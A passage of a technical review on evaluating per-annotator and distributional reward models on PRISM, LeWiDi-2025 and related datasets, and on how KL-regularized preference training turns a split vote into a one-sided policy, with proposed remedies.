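In all of these tests, information can leak from the test data into the training data when one person's conversation is split between them. An opening prompt in PRISM usually has up to four scored answers, which make six preference pairs. If the training data show that a person scored A above B and B above C, they also reveal that the person prefers A to C. Splitting by turn still leaks information, because the top-rated answer continues the conversation and appears in the history of every later turn. A model given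 a later turn can therefore infer which opening answer won. The turns also share a topic, so a model may learn what someone thinks about one subject and appear to have learned their general taste.

Raj measured how much the choice of test ratings matters for PEBS, the correction for people's use of the rating scale. PEBS reduced prediction error by 8.58% when the test used a random selection of each person's ratings, by 7.55% when it used each person's latest ratings, and by 5.88% when it used whole conversations excluded from fitting the correction. Nearly a third of the improvement with the random split therefore depended on having other ratings from the same conversation.

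### Results from LeWiDi-2025

The LeWiDi-2025 competition tested known people on new items. For irony, Leonardelli and colleagues scored predictions of each annotator's label by error rate, which is the share of an item's annotators whose label the system got wrong. For the sarcasm and paraphrase ratings, they used the average distance from the actual ratings as a fraction of the scale:

error on one item = (1/n) · Σ |actual − predicted| / range of the scale

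They then averaged over items, so a rating on an item with two annotators counts about ten times as much as a rating on an item with 21. Annotators for the inference dataset can choose several labels, and its error rate treats each label as a separate yes-or-no question.

Sorensen and Choi (2025) describe the winning system in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*. They trained a 12-billion-parameter language model on more than 40 datasets with varied human answers, then on the competition data. To predict a person's label, they prompted the model with the person's demographics, as many of the person's past ratings as would fit, and the new item. The table gives scores (lower is better) for this system, two reduced versions of it, the second- and third-place systems, and the competition's baselines.

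| System | Irony | Sarcasm | Paraphrase | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-ICL | 0.289 | 0.156 | 0.119 | 0.270 |
| Opt-ICL without demographics | 0.295 | 0.156 | 0.122 | 0.268 |
| Opt-ICL with one past rating | 0.305 | 0.185 | 0.216 | 0.321 |
| DeMeVa | 0.300 | 0.172 | 0.134 | 0.228 |
| twinhter | 0.319 | 0.228 | 0.080 | 0.124 |
| Most frequent label | 0.316 | 0.239 | 0.362 | 0.345 |
| Random | 0.499 | 0.352 | 0.367 | 0.497 |

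Giving every annotator the most frequent label produced an error rate of 0.316 on the irony data, and the best system reduced this only to 0.289. No other team did significantly better than the baseline. Leonardelli and colleagues suspect that the large number of annotators made the task difficult. With 506 annotators, the irony data resemble a preference dataset more closely than the two small collections. Systems did much better on the small collections, but there they had about 400 ratings from each of four people and written explanations of the labels, which preference datasets seldom include.

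Some people probably call many more replies ironic than others do, so even the small improvement on irony may come from learning how often each person uses the label rather than which replies they find ironic. A baseline that always predicted each person's most frequent label would capture this difference without using the text, but the competition didn't include one.

Past ratings helped Opt-ICL more than demographics did. Removing the demographics raised its error slightly on irony and made no significant difference elsewhere, while cutting the past ratings to one raised its error on all four datasets. The prompt had room for only about 16 of the roughly 120 training ratings from each irony annotator, so a longer history might help more. Demographics did help one team, which trained a smaller model and found that nationality and ethnicity improved its predictions.

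The three systems that predicted vote shares best all calculated them from predictions for individual annotators. Sorensen and Choi averaged the predicted probabilities for the annotators who had labelled each item. But a system with no information about annotators, trained directly to minimize Manhattan distance, tied with theirs on irony, with a distance of 0.428 against their 0.422. Modelling individuals is therefore a good way to predict vote shares, but other methods can also work well.

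Every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data. Leonardelli and colleagues acknowledge that the competition therefore didn't measure how well systems predict the labels of new annotators.

### Accuracy on PRISM

In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) tested reward models on new people, using a few examples from each. They built a benchmark, PersonalRewardBench, from PRISM and Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare anonymous chatbots. They used half of the people for testing and the rest for training and tuning. They put each person's conversations in chronological order, let the model learn from the first 70%, and tested it on the last 30%. PersonalRewardBench is unrelated to *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), on which the best reward model reached 75.94%.

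Their own method, SynthesizeMe, uses a language model to generate possible reasons for each of a person's choices. The method keeps the reasons that help predict that person's other choices, turns them into a short description of the person, and adds a few informative past choices. A language model judge then uses this text to predict new choices.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *P-GenRM*, reran most of the same methods and added a new one. P-GenRM reads some of a person's past choices and writes a description of what that person would want in an answer to the current prompt. It then turns the description into weighted criteria and scores each answer against them. The table gives the percentage of PRISM choices that each method predicted correctly with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. GPO, VPL and PAL are earlier reward models that learn from a person's past choices.

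| Method | Ryan and colleagues | Zhang, Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Language model as judge | 52.8 | 52.0 |
| Judge with demographics | 54.1 | 53.0 |
| Judge with SynthesizeMe | 55.2 | 54.7 |
| GPO | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| VPL | 58.2 | 58.3 |
| PAL | 54.2 | 56.7 |
| Ordinary reward model trained on PRISM | 64.3 | 63.3 |
| The same reward model with SynthesizeMe | 62.7 | 62.8 |
| P-GenRM | – | 65.3 |
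| P-GenRM with 24 scores per answer | – | 68.1 |

The ordinary reward model takes no information about the person as input, but it scored at least five points higher than every earlier personalized method. Part of its lead may come from having more training data. It doesn't need a history for each person, so Ryan and colleagues could train it on unfiltered data, including earlier choices by the people in the test set. Adding SynthesizeMe's descriptions to this reward model made no detectable difference on PRISM at any of the three model sizes tested.

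P-GenRM scored two points above the ordinary reward model, but it also reasons in writing before it scores an answer, so knowledge of the person may not explain the whole difference. The final row averages 16 scores based on the person's own history and eight based on the histories of similar people. Most of its gain over P-GenRM alone comes from averaging, since averaging 32 scores based only on the person's own history reached 67.7%.

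When Zhang, Lin and colleagues used only the eight similar people's histories, accuracy fell to 57.7%. This is good evidence that P-GenRM relies on the individual's history, but it doesn't show how much that history adds, because using only other people's histories may be worse than using none. Training and testing the same model with no history would show how much it adds.

A profile alone improves predictions for new people only slightly. Zhang, Lin and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 model different parts of PRISM participants' profiles, without their past choices. Accuracy rose from 62.4% with no profile to 63.3% with demographics and 64.2% with the person's own instructions for an ideal AI. Ryan and colleagues found past choices more useful than demographics with their two larger judges, and the difference was 3.9 points with the largest. Demographics were more useful with their smallest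 judge.

Past choices are most informative when they cover varied subjects. On Chatbot Arena, each additional past choice improved SynthesizeMe's accuracy by about 0.8 points. PRISM showed no such trend, and Ryan and colleagues suggest this is because extra choices there usually come from the same few conversations.

In *EpiPersona*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) try to separate a person's lasting traits from what they wanted in one conversation. Their model converts each past choice into a vector, then replaces that vector with the nearest entry in a codebook shared across people. The limited number of entries pushes the model to discard details of the conversation and keep what similar choices have in common. The model then combines the entries with the new prompt to predict a reward. They report notable gains on PRISM in a difficult test where the new conversation differs from the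 earlier ones. Any per-annotator model should be tested this way, because the test separates knowledge of the person from knowledge of a topic they have already discussed.

Some papers evaluate personalized reward models on simulated users. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) uses two datasets that assign each user a preference for certain qualities in a response, and PersonalLLM, in which combinations of reward models stand in for people. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) takes profiles and prompts from PRISM, but GPT-4o made the roughly 110,000 choices while playing the participants. High accuracy on such data shows that a method can recover the rules behind the simulation. A result "on PRISM" may not use the participants' own ratings, so this is worth checking.

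### How filtering changes a score

PersonalRewardBench doesn't contain a random sample of PRISM. Ryan and colleagues dropped pairs whose scores were less than 10 points apart and then applied three filters:

| Requirement | Pairs left | People left |
|---|---|---|
| The person has at least five pairs | 52,580 | 1,294 |
| GPT-4o-mini considers the prompt and answers open to reasonable disagreement | 26,663 | 734 |
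| Five language models do not all agree on the better answer | 16,705 | 720 |

The last filter removes the pairs that are easiest for language models, so it necessarily lowers their accuracy. Without profile information, o3 scored 56.3% on the filtered benchmark and 62.4% on a 15% sample of PRISM that appears to be unfiltered. A score in the fifties on PersonalRewardBench therefore doesn't mean that a model would do little better than guessing on ordinary PRISM pairs.

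Trained reward models seem to lose less accuracy from the filter. Raj's ordinary reward model predicted 64.0% of new people's choices on unfiltered pairs, about the same as the ordinary reward models on the filtered benchmark. The comparison is rough because the models and samples differ, but it suggests that much of the 11-point gap between the ordinary reward model and the language-model judge comes from how the pairs were selected. Llama-3.3-70B, one of the five models used in the filter, was also one of the judges that Ryan and colleagues tested.

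Disagreement among language models isn't evidence that people would disagree. The models may disagree because both answers are equally good. PRISM can't be used to check whether people would disagree, because nearly every answer in it has only one rating. A tester should report accuracy before and after filtering, and compare each personalized model with an unpersonalized one on the same pairs.

The reward models that Verhoeven and colleagues trained on PRISM relied on the style of popular chatbots. They also favoured longer answers, and did worse on new pairs in which the person had chosen the shorter answer. Relying on style and length raises accuracy for most people but gives the model no information about any particular person.

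Verhoeven and colleagues recommend holding out whole groups of users or response models. For PRISM, a tester could train on answers from some of the 21 chatbots and test on answers from the others. The tester should also report accuracy separately for later turns, where both answers come from the same chatbot, so its identity can't help the reward model's predictions.

### PEBS and the use of the rating scale

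PEBS uses a slope α and an offset β for each person to convert a shared reward, here from a model trained on PRISM, into that person's score. Fitting both numbers separately for each person gives unreliable results when that person has few ratings, so PEBS moves them towards the population's values. For the slope,

α_used = ω · α_own + (1 − ω) · α_population

ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

Here τ² is the variance of true slopes between people, and V is the sampling variance of this person's estimate. More ratings make V smaller and bring ω closer to 1, which gives the person's own estimate more weight. The offset works the same way. To estimate τ², Raj takes the variance of the fitted slopes, subtracts the part due to sampling error, and sets the result to zero if it is negative.

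In PRISM, people's offsets have a variance of about 116, or a standard deviation of 11 points. Individual ratings scatter by about 23.5 points around the shared fit. With five ratings, V for the offset is 23.5²/5, or about 110, so ω is about 0.51. If a person's five ratings average 20 points above the shared prediction, PEBS raises its later predictions for that person by about 10 points. With the same average over 20 ratings, it would raise them by about 16 points.

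Raj tested PEBS on 1,394 people, using the root mean squared error on the 100-point scale:

| Correction | Error | Change |
|---|---|---|
| One slope and offset for everybody | 25.52 | – |
| Separate fit for each person | 23.73 | −7.02% |
| PEBS | 23.33 | −8.58% |

The 95% interval for the PEBS improvement runs from 7.59% to 9.42%. The error is still more than 23 points, so PEBS can't predict an individual score precisely, and errors rose for about 28% of people. The method moves its estimates for unusual raters towards the average, especially those with few ratings, so a tester should report the range of results across people as well as the mean. PEBS did worse than the shared correction with about three ratings per person and began to do better at five.

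PEBS can't improve accuracy on preference pairs because positive slopes leave the ranking of answers unchanged. Accuracy was 68.34% with and without it, higher than the 64.0% for new people, probably because the reward model had trained on many of the same choices. The slope can still change the predicted probability of a choice, and the average log loss on pairs fell by 5.7%. The median change was close to zero, so most of that improvement came from a minority of cases.

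Testers therefore need to report both errors on individual scores and pair accuracy. Score errors alone could make PEBS look like progress in predicting preferences, and pair accuracy alone would not show its effect at all. On the same test with unseen conversations, P-GenRM reduced score error by 8.13%, compared with 5.88% for PEBS. It can also change which answer a person is predicted to prefer.

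The method's success also depends on the type of rating. On PluriHarms, PEBS reduced error by 9.66%. On MultiPref, whose annotators choose among a few ordered categories, Raj's formula predicted an 18% improvement, but the actual improvement was 0.5%.

Demographics can't replace the individual corrections. Raj checked whether age, gender, region, education, political orientation or English fluency explained the slopes and offsets. Only the link between gender and offset was statistically significant, and it explained less than 2% of the variation.

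### The scrambled-reward control

Most of the improvement from PEBS on PRISM comes from correcting offsets, which doesn't depend on the reward model's judgment of the answers. This correction alone reduced error by 7.46%, and Raj found that this kind of gain appears even when the reward model's scores are scrambled. If a person usually gives high scores, raising every prediction for that person will help regardless of what the answers contain. Only the slope correction needs real information from the reward model, and adding it improved the result by about one percentage point.

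On PluriHarms, by contrast, correcting only the slopes or only the offsets made predictions worse, while correcting both improved them. The control is therefore needed on each dataset.

The tester shuffles the reward model's scores among the answers that each person rated. This keeps the person's ratings and the spread of the model's scores, but breaks the connection between the two. The tester then fits both the shared and the personal correction again, measures the improvement, and repeats this with several random shuffles. If the real scores give an improvement of 8.6% and the shuffled ones give 7.5%, only the difference is evidence that the model has learned how the person responds to different answers.

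Other per-annotator models need controls suited to their inputs. For a model that reads past ratings, the tester can replace each person's history with a random person's. For labels such as irony, the tester should include a baseline that predicts each person's most frequent label. In a test on preference pairs, a personal offset cancels out, but a habit such as always choosing the second answer does not. The tester should therefore randomize the order of the answers.

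### Adding up individual predictions

A per-annotator model that passes these tests may still misrepresent the group as a whole. If several people judged the same items, a tester can check for this by combining the individual predictions.

The first step is to average the annotators' predicted probabilities rather than count their most likely choices. Suppose each of ten annotators has a 60% chance of choosing answer A. The most likely choice for every annotator is A, so counting these choices gives a predicted vote share of 100%, while averaging the probabilities gives the correct 60%.

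The tester must also decide whose predictions to average. Sorensen and Choi averaged over the people who had actually labelled each item, which gives the model an advantage over one that predicts the vote of an unknown group. If q_i is the true probability that person i chooses A, and their choices are independent, the sampling floor for n known people is

Σ q_i(1 − q_i) / n²

If two of four known annotators always choose A and the other two always choose B, this floor is zero. For four unknown annotators from an evenly split population, it is 0.0625. To compare a per-annotator model fairly with a distributional one, the tester should average the per-annotator model's predictions over the whole pool of annotators and then apply the usual correction for sampling error.

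Correct vote shares still don't show that the model has identified the right camps, and LeWiDi-2025 didn't test this. Suppose the same N people judged items k and l. Let y be 1 if a person chose the first answer and 0 if not, let v be the observed vote share, and let q̄ be the average prediction. The tester compares

observed: (1/N) · Σ (y_ik − v_k)(y_il − v_l)

predicted: (1/N) · Σ (q_ik − q̄_k)(q_il − q̄_l)

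Each expression is a covariance, which is positive if people who choose the first answer on one item tend to choose the first answer on the other, and negative if they tend to choose the second. In the school uniform and phone ban example, the observed value is 0.25 if there are two consistent camps and zero if the splits are unrelated.

A model can do well on the other tests and fail this one. For example, if annotators form two equal camps whose members always vote together, a model might predict 0.6 for each person in one camp and 0.4 for each person in the other. It correctly predicts everyone's more likely choice, and its predicted vote share is exactly 0.5. But its predicted covariance is only 0.01, because it predicts weak preferences for people who always vote with their camp. Methods that move individual predictions towards the average, such as PEBS, are especially likely to make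 this mistake.

People's random slips don't bias the comparison as long as slips on different items are independent. The covariance for a single pair of items is still noisy. With 100 people and two unrelated, evenly split items, chance alone typically produces a covariance of about 0.025 in either direction. In PluriHarms, 100 people all rated the same 150 prompts, which make 11,175 pairs, so the tester can look for a pattern across many comparisons. Because the ratings are scores rather than choices, the tester should first subtract each person's average rating. Otherwise, people who give high harm scores to everything will seem to form a camp.

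The training data must exclude every annotator's judgments of both items in each comparison. The tester should report the correlation between the predicted and observed covariances and also compare their sizes, because a correlation alone would not reveal that a model's predictions are too small, such as 0.01 where the observed value is 0.25.

As a control, the tester can shuffle the model's predictions among people, separately for each item. This leaves every predicted vote share unchanged but removes any information about who sides with whom. If the correlation is just as high after shuffling, the model hasn't identified the camps. PRISM has too few shared answers for this test. Community Alignment might have enough, but the tester would first need to count how many people judged both prompts in each pair.

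## Why an accurate reward model can still train a policy with one opinion

Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and a reward model predicts exactly that. At a common setting of β, standard training on this reward model pushes the policy toward giving A about 98% of the time. Collecting more votes doesn't help, because the amplification comes from the training objective. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) note in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* that effects of this kind persist however large the preference dataset grows.

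### The policy that training aims for

For a single prompt, the usual objective, average reward minus the KL penalty, is

J(π) = Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ π(y) · ln(π(y) / π_ref(y))

where the sums run over all possible responses y. The best policy, which maximizes J, is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, solve the formula for the reward, which gives r(y) = β · ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β · ln Z, and substitute it into J. The starting model cancels out:

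J(π) = β · ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. A KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so J is highest when π equals π*.

For any two responses, Z cancels as well:

π*(A) / π*(B) = [π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)] · exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

A response's probability under the trained policy depends exponentially on its reward, so small gaps in reward have large effects. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) give the example of two responses that are equally likely under the starting model and whose rewards differ by 0.1. With β = 0.001, the response with the higher reward becomes more than 10^43 times as likely as the other. They conclude that a policy with little diversity is often the correct solution to the problem developers set, so a better training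 algorithm would only reach it more reliably.

### From 60% to 98%

A calibrated Bradley-Terry model that predicts a vote share of p for A has a reward gap of ln(p/(1 − p)). If the starting model gives both answers equally often, the odds of A under the best policy are

(p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove an equivalent result and report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. At those settings, training raises the odds in the vote to a power between 10 and 100.

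| People who prefer A | A's share at β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% | Over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 99.9999% | Over 99.9999% |

Perfect training would reach these policies. Developers often stop earlier, which leaves the policy closer to the starting model. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, accept that stopping early reduces the distortion, but training still moves the policy toward the same end point.

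Researchers disagree about which part of the objective causes the collapse to one opinion. Xiao and colleagues and Slocum and colleagues attribute it to the KL penalty, while *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to maximizing average reward, which the penalty only counteracts. The formula supports part of each view. Without the penalty, the best policy would always give A, even if only 51% of people preferred it, so the penalty does limit collapse. But it does this by pulling the policy towards the starting model, whose mix of answers may be very different from the split in the votes.

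*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) gives a proof that the penalty prevents collapse, because every response the starting model could give keeps a probability above zero. This guarantee is weak, since with an 80% majority and β = 0.01, the minority's answer keeps a probability of about 10^−60.

Changing the penalty helps only a little. Some developers use the forward KL divergence, which swaps the two distributions. Under GX-Chen and colleagues' formula for that case, the policy would give a 60% majority's answer 89% of the time at β = 0.1 and 99% of the time at β = 0.01. The problem also doesn't depend on the Bradley-Terry model. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) analyses a population split almost evenly into two camps. In its idealized setting, the policy always gives the larger camp's answer, both under RLHF and under a rival method that seeks the policy hardest to beat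 in pairwise comparisons.

### What the starting model contributes

Real starting models rarely give two answers equally often. If 60% of annotators prefer A but the starting model gives B nine times as often as A, the trained policy gives A 14% of the time at β = 1 and 87% of the time at β = 0.1. If the starting model already gives A 60% of the time, training at β = 1 applies the same preference again and raises A's share to 69%.

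Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) prove in *Explicit Preference Optimization* that a broader version of that last problem affects direct preference optimization (DPO) and a family of related methods. DPO trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Under mild assumptions, if one of these methods improves the policy on prompts where the starting model is far from people's preferences, it must also make the policy worse on prompts where the starting model already matches them.

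When the vote is exactly even, the two rewards are equal, the exponential is 1, and the policy keeps the starting model's odds at every value of β. If the starting model gives A 95% of the time, the trained policy will too, even though the reward model correctly predicts that people are evenly split.

A position also has many possible wordings, and its share is the sum over all of them:

π*(position) ∝ Σ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β), summed over the responses y that take that position

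When β is small, the few wordings with the highest rewards dominate this sum. Suppose every answer for position A has a reward of 0.4. Among answers for position B, 99% have a reward of 0 and 1% are so well written that they have a reward of 1. If the starting model takes both positions equally often, the trained policy takes position A 59% of the time at β = 1, but only 20% at β = 0.1. Most people prefer a typical answer for A to a typical answer for B, and the rewards may be perfectly accurate. The policy still mostly argues for B at β = 0.1 because the best answers argue for B.

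### Where the predicted spread goes

A distributional reward model predicts more than an average, but the objective uses only the average. If R is a random reward drawn from the predicted distribution for response y, and μ(y) is that distribution's mean, then

E[R] = E[μ(y)], with y sampled from the policy

Drawing a fresh random reward for each sampled response makes training noisier but doesn't preserve the disagreement, because the expected objective and the best policy stay the same.

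Suppose 60% of people value answer A at 1 and answer B at −1, and the other 40% hold the reverse values. The first group gains 2 units from getting A instead of B, and the second loses 2. The average values are 0.2 for A and −0.2 for B, a gap of 0.4. If the starting model gives both answers equally often and β = 0.1, a policy trained on these averages has odds of e^4, or about 55 to 1, in favor of A, so it gives A 98% of the time. Training would produce the same policy if everyone valued A at 0.2 and B at −0.2, even though nobody would disagree.

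If we train a separate policy on each camp's rewards, the first policy almost always gives A and the second almost always gives B, because the gap is 2 units in each camp. Using the first policy for 60% of requests and the second for 40% gives A 60% of the time. This method also draws at random from the predicted rewards, but each draw picks a reward function that stays fixed throughout a policy's training, so the camps' rewards don't cancel out.

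The two approaches also treat strong preferences differently. If the smaller camp cared twice as much, the average would favour B by 0.4 and the single policy would give B 98% of the time. The mixture would still give A 60% of the time, because its proportions depend only on the number of people in each camp.

Matching the population means fewer users get the answer they prefer. If the system picks one of the two policies at random, a user gets their preferred answer with probability 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%, whereas always giving A would satisfy 60% of users. Random sampling therefore makes most sense when variety is valuable in itself. Halpern and colleagues suggest using it for creative work and recommendations.

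### What each use of disagreement requires

The table applies five approaches to the two camps. All of them use the disagreement, but they need the reward model to be accurate about different things.

| Approach | How often A appears | What has to be accurate |
|---|---|---|
| One policy per reward function, mixed by weight | 60% | Each function's ranking of responses, and its weight |
| One policy that receives information about the user | 60% across all users | Predictions for individual users |
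| β = 1 with an even starting model | 60% | The size of every reward gap |
| Penalty for missing a target stance distribution | Between 60% and 98% | The target, and the labelling of each response's position |
| Lower rewards for divisive answers | 98% if A and B are the only options | Which answers divide people |

When a reward model combines several weighted reward functions, one with a small weight can do little damage to the predicted vote shares and still train a policy that most people would reject. Halpern and colleagues prove that developers can remove extreme functions with limited loss of calibration. But this guarantee is weakest where opinion is most divided, because a function counts as extreme only if it disagrees with annotators more than some multiple of the lowest achievable rate, plus a margin. The multiple must be at least two. If every pair splits 60 to 40, even the best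 function disagrees with 40% of the votes, so a multiple of 2.5 plus the margin puts the limit above 100% and no function counts as extreme.

If the policy knows who is asking, the formula applies to each user separately, and a small β makes the policy more likely to give each person the answer they prefer. Errors in the individual predictions can be hard to detect from the overall mix of answers. Suppose the reward model identifies the preferred answer for 65% of the people in each group. The policy then gives A 53% of the time, fairly close to the target of 60%, but 35% of users get the answer they dislike. When a conversation contains no information about the user, the best policy follows the average reward and gives A 98% of the time.

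**Setting β to match preferences.** The policy depends only on r/β, so β = 1 matches preferences only if the reward gaps are the right size. A model that doubles every gap still ranks all responses correctly, but at β = 1 it turns a 60% majority into 69%. Reward models trained on majority labels tend to inflate gaps in this way. Zhang and colleagues found an average gap of 1.34 on sharply divided pairs, and at β = 1 a policy trained on that gap would give the favoured response 79% of the time.

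The approach also needs a starting model with no preference between responses, and language models aren't like that. Xiao and colleagues therefore replace the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probability:

E[r(y) − ln π(y)]

The best policy is then proportional to exp(r(y)), which matches the Bradley-Terry shares for any pair. They prove that any other penalty or bonus that achieves this differs only by terms that don't change the best policy.

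Without a starting model to constrain it, however, the policy spreads probability over meaningless text. One of the models Xiao and colleagues tested has a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens, which allows about 10^47 sequences of ten tokens. Even if each nonsensical sequence scores 20 points below a sensible answer, together they receive far more probability than that answer. The trained model did lose its fluency, so Xiao and colleagues apply the bonus only to responses that the starting model considers likely enough, and keep the ordinary KL penalty for the rest.

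Slocum and colleagues split the KL penalty into two parts, with a weight α on entropy and a separate weight β on staying close to the starting model:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) · exp(r(y)/α)

With α = 1 and β = 0.1, a starting model that favours B nine to one has much less influence, so the 60% majority gets 55% of the answers instead of 14%. They found that a smaller α worked better in practice, because quality falls as α rises. They suggest that noise in the votes is one reason.

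GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy adjusts the rewards so that every response above a quality threshold becomes equally likely. If only two answers pass, the policy gives each one half the time, whether people split 60 to 40 or 90 to 10 between them.

**Penalizing distance from a target.** Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, let the developer choose the stance distribution directly. Let p(s) be how often the policy takes position s on a prompt, and q(s) how often it should. The objective is

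E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) − γ · KL(p ‖ q)

The paper's β is the inverse of the β used here, so a larger β in the paper means stronger optimization. Its η is likewise 1/γ.

Dierking and colleagues start from a strict version, which maximizes the usual objective while keeping KL(p ‖ q) below a limit, and show that a suitable γ gives the same policy. Their main theorem describes that policy. If π* is the ordinary best policy and p* is its stance distribution, then

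π_new(y) = π*(y) · p_new(s) / p*(s), where s is the position that y takes

Every response that takes the same position is scaled by the same factor. The correction changes how often the policy argues for A, but the best-written arguments for A remain the most likely ones. A second theorem gives the new shares:

p_new(s) ∝ p*(s)^(1−w) · q(s)^w, with w = γ / (β + γ)

In the two-camp example, the ordinary policy gives A 98% of the time and the target is 60%. With β = 0.1, A's share is 90% for γ = 0.1, 68% for γ = 1 and 61% for γ = 10. Reducing β further no longer causes complete collapse. As β approaches zero,

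p_new(s) ∝ q(s) · exp(M(s)/γ)

where M(s) is the highest reward of any response that takes position s. With γ = 1, A's share levels off at 69%. A small γ still allows a position to become very rare.

If the target comes from a survey, the reward model doesn't have to predict disagreement. If it comes from predicted vote shares, the policy is trained to match any errors in them. The method also needs a way to identify each response's position, and Dierking and colleagues use a language model for this. Estimating the shares for each prompt would take many samples, so in practice they pool responses from all the prompts that raise the same value conflict. They argue that this is the more natural target, because users see the mix across many prompts. But a policy could meet a pooled target of 60% by always giving position A on 60% of the prompts and always giving position B on the others, even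 if people were split on every prompt.

A developer can penalize divisive answers by subtracting a multiple of the predicted standard deviation from each answer's average reward. In the two-camp example, A and B both have a standard deviation of 0.98, so the subtraction leaves the gap between them unchanged and the policy still gives A 98% of the time. The subtraction does change the policy when a less divisive answer is available. Suppose answer C explains both sides, everyone values it at 0, and the starting model gives all three answers equally often. At β = 0.1, a policy trained on the averages gives A 87% of the time and C 12%. Subtracting half the standard deviation raises C to 95%. The policy then avoids the dispute instead of reflecting it, which may be what the developer wants. But if the standard deviation partly measures the reward model's own uncertainty rather than disagreement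 between people, the policy will also avoid answers that are merely unusual.

### Why pairwise shares don't determine first choices

When a question has more than two possible answers, knowing the exact vote share for every pair of answers isn't enough to determine the right distribution of stances. Suppose people can favour raising a tax (A), leaving it alone (B) or cutting it (C). In one population, half the people rank the options A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A. In another, all six possible rankings are equally common. Every pair splits 50 to 50 in both populations, but nobody in the first ranks B first, while a third of the second does.

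A Bradley-Terry model gives all three options the same reward in either case, so with an even starting model the policy takes each position a third of the time, whatever the value of β. That matches first choices in the second population but not in the first. Slocum and colleagues' proof for more than two answers avoids the problem by assuming that people's choices follow the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to many options:

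P(y is the first choice) = exp(r(y)) / Σ exp(r(y′)), summed over all the options y′

The first population breaks this assumption.

Ensembles have the same difficulty. Two equally weighted reward functions, one ranking the options A, B, C and the other C, B, A, have zero pairwise calibration error in both populations. Six equally weighted functions, one for each possible ranking, also have zero error. With strong optimization, policies trained on the two functions would never recommend leaving the tax alone, while policies trained on the six would recommend it a third of the time.

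A policy trained with an entropy bonus would also favour whichever position can be worded in more ways. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, and B has two wordings that everybody considers equally good. The Plackett-Luce shares for A and the two wordings of B are then 1.5 to 1 to 1, so A gets only 43% of the total. Defining the target over positions, as Dierking and colleagues do, avoids this.

Asking people for their first choice gives more direct evidence. Community Alignment collects first choices from sets of four responses, but a tester would still have to label each response's position, and people can only choose among the positions they see. Annotator identifiers can also help if the same people judge several pairs. In the first population, everybody who prefers raising the tax to leaving it alone also prefers leaving it alone to cutting it, while in the second only a third of those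 who prefer raising it do.

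## What experiments show about transfer from reward model to policy

A complete experiment on transfer would train policies on reward models that differ in how well they predict disagreement, then compare each policy's stance distribution with people's opinions. Of the experiments discussed here, the one by Dierking and colleagues comes closest. They varied how divided the training labels were and measured which side the trained policy took. Labels split 75 to 25 produced almost the same policies as unanimous labels. But the split was artificial, and they didn't vary the reward models' calibration separately. Other studies provide weaker evidence about opinion, since they compare the responses that different reward functions favour or test whether more accurate reward models lead to better answers.

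### Policies trained on divided labels

Dierking and colleagues used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable answers each. One question is whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. Each question belongs to one of six cultural dimensions, such as individualism versus collectivism, and its two answers fall at opposite ends of that dimension. The researchers reserved 1,536 questions for testing, including all those about work and family.

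One experiment used three sets of preference labels for each pole of each dimension. In the first set, the labels favoured that pole on every question. In the other two, they favoured the opposite pole on a random 25% or 45% of the questions. A reward model was trained on each set and then used to train Llama 3.1, with values of β from 0.2 down to 0.001 (the paper lists the inverses, 5 to 1,000). The trained policies were then given the test questions without a named perspective, and the measure was the number of questions on which the majority pole's answer was more likely.

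| Labels for the majority pole | Questions where the reward model favours it | Questions where the policy favours it, β = 0.2 | Questions where the policy favours it, β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97% | 52% | 92% |
| 75% | 96% | 58% | 93% |
| 55% | 66% | 47% | 70% |

The reward-model column is an average of the test results for each dimension and pole.

A reward model trained on labels that favoured the majority pole 75% of the time favoured that pole on 96% of the questions. The flipped labels were chosen at random, so nothing in a question shows whether its label was flipped, and the best prediction for every question is that 75% of labels favour the majority pole. The majority answer therefore gets a slightly higher reward on almost every question, and strong optimization turns this small difference into a one-sided policy.

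When 55% of the labels favoured the majority pole, the policy chose that pole 70% of the time. It was probably following its reward model, which favoured the majority pole on only about 66% of the questions. Each reward model learned from fewer than 260 labels, and a 55% majority is hard to detect in so few. The policy's minority answers therefore probably come from the reward model's errors and not from the disagreement in the labels.

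The measure also counts the questions on which a policy leans towards the majority answer. A policy that gives that answer 51% of the time on every question therefore scores 100%, the same as one that always gives it. The results don't show the distribution of stances on any one question.

Free-text answers give a rough measure of how far the policies leaned toward the trained position. A language model rated one answer per question from 1 to 7, where 4 was balanced and 7 fully supported the trained position. With unanimous labels, the average rating was 4.42 at β = 0.2, 5.50 at β = 0.02 and 6.16 at β = 0.001. Training had used only two fixed answers per question, so the trained position carried over to new answers that the policy generated.

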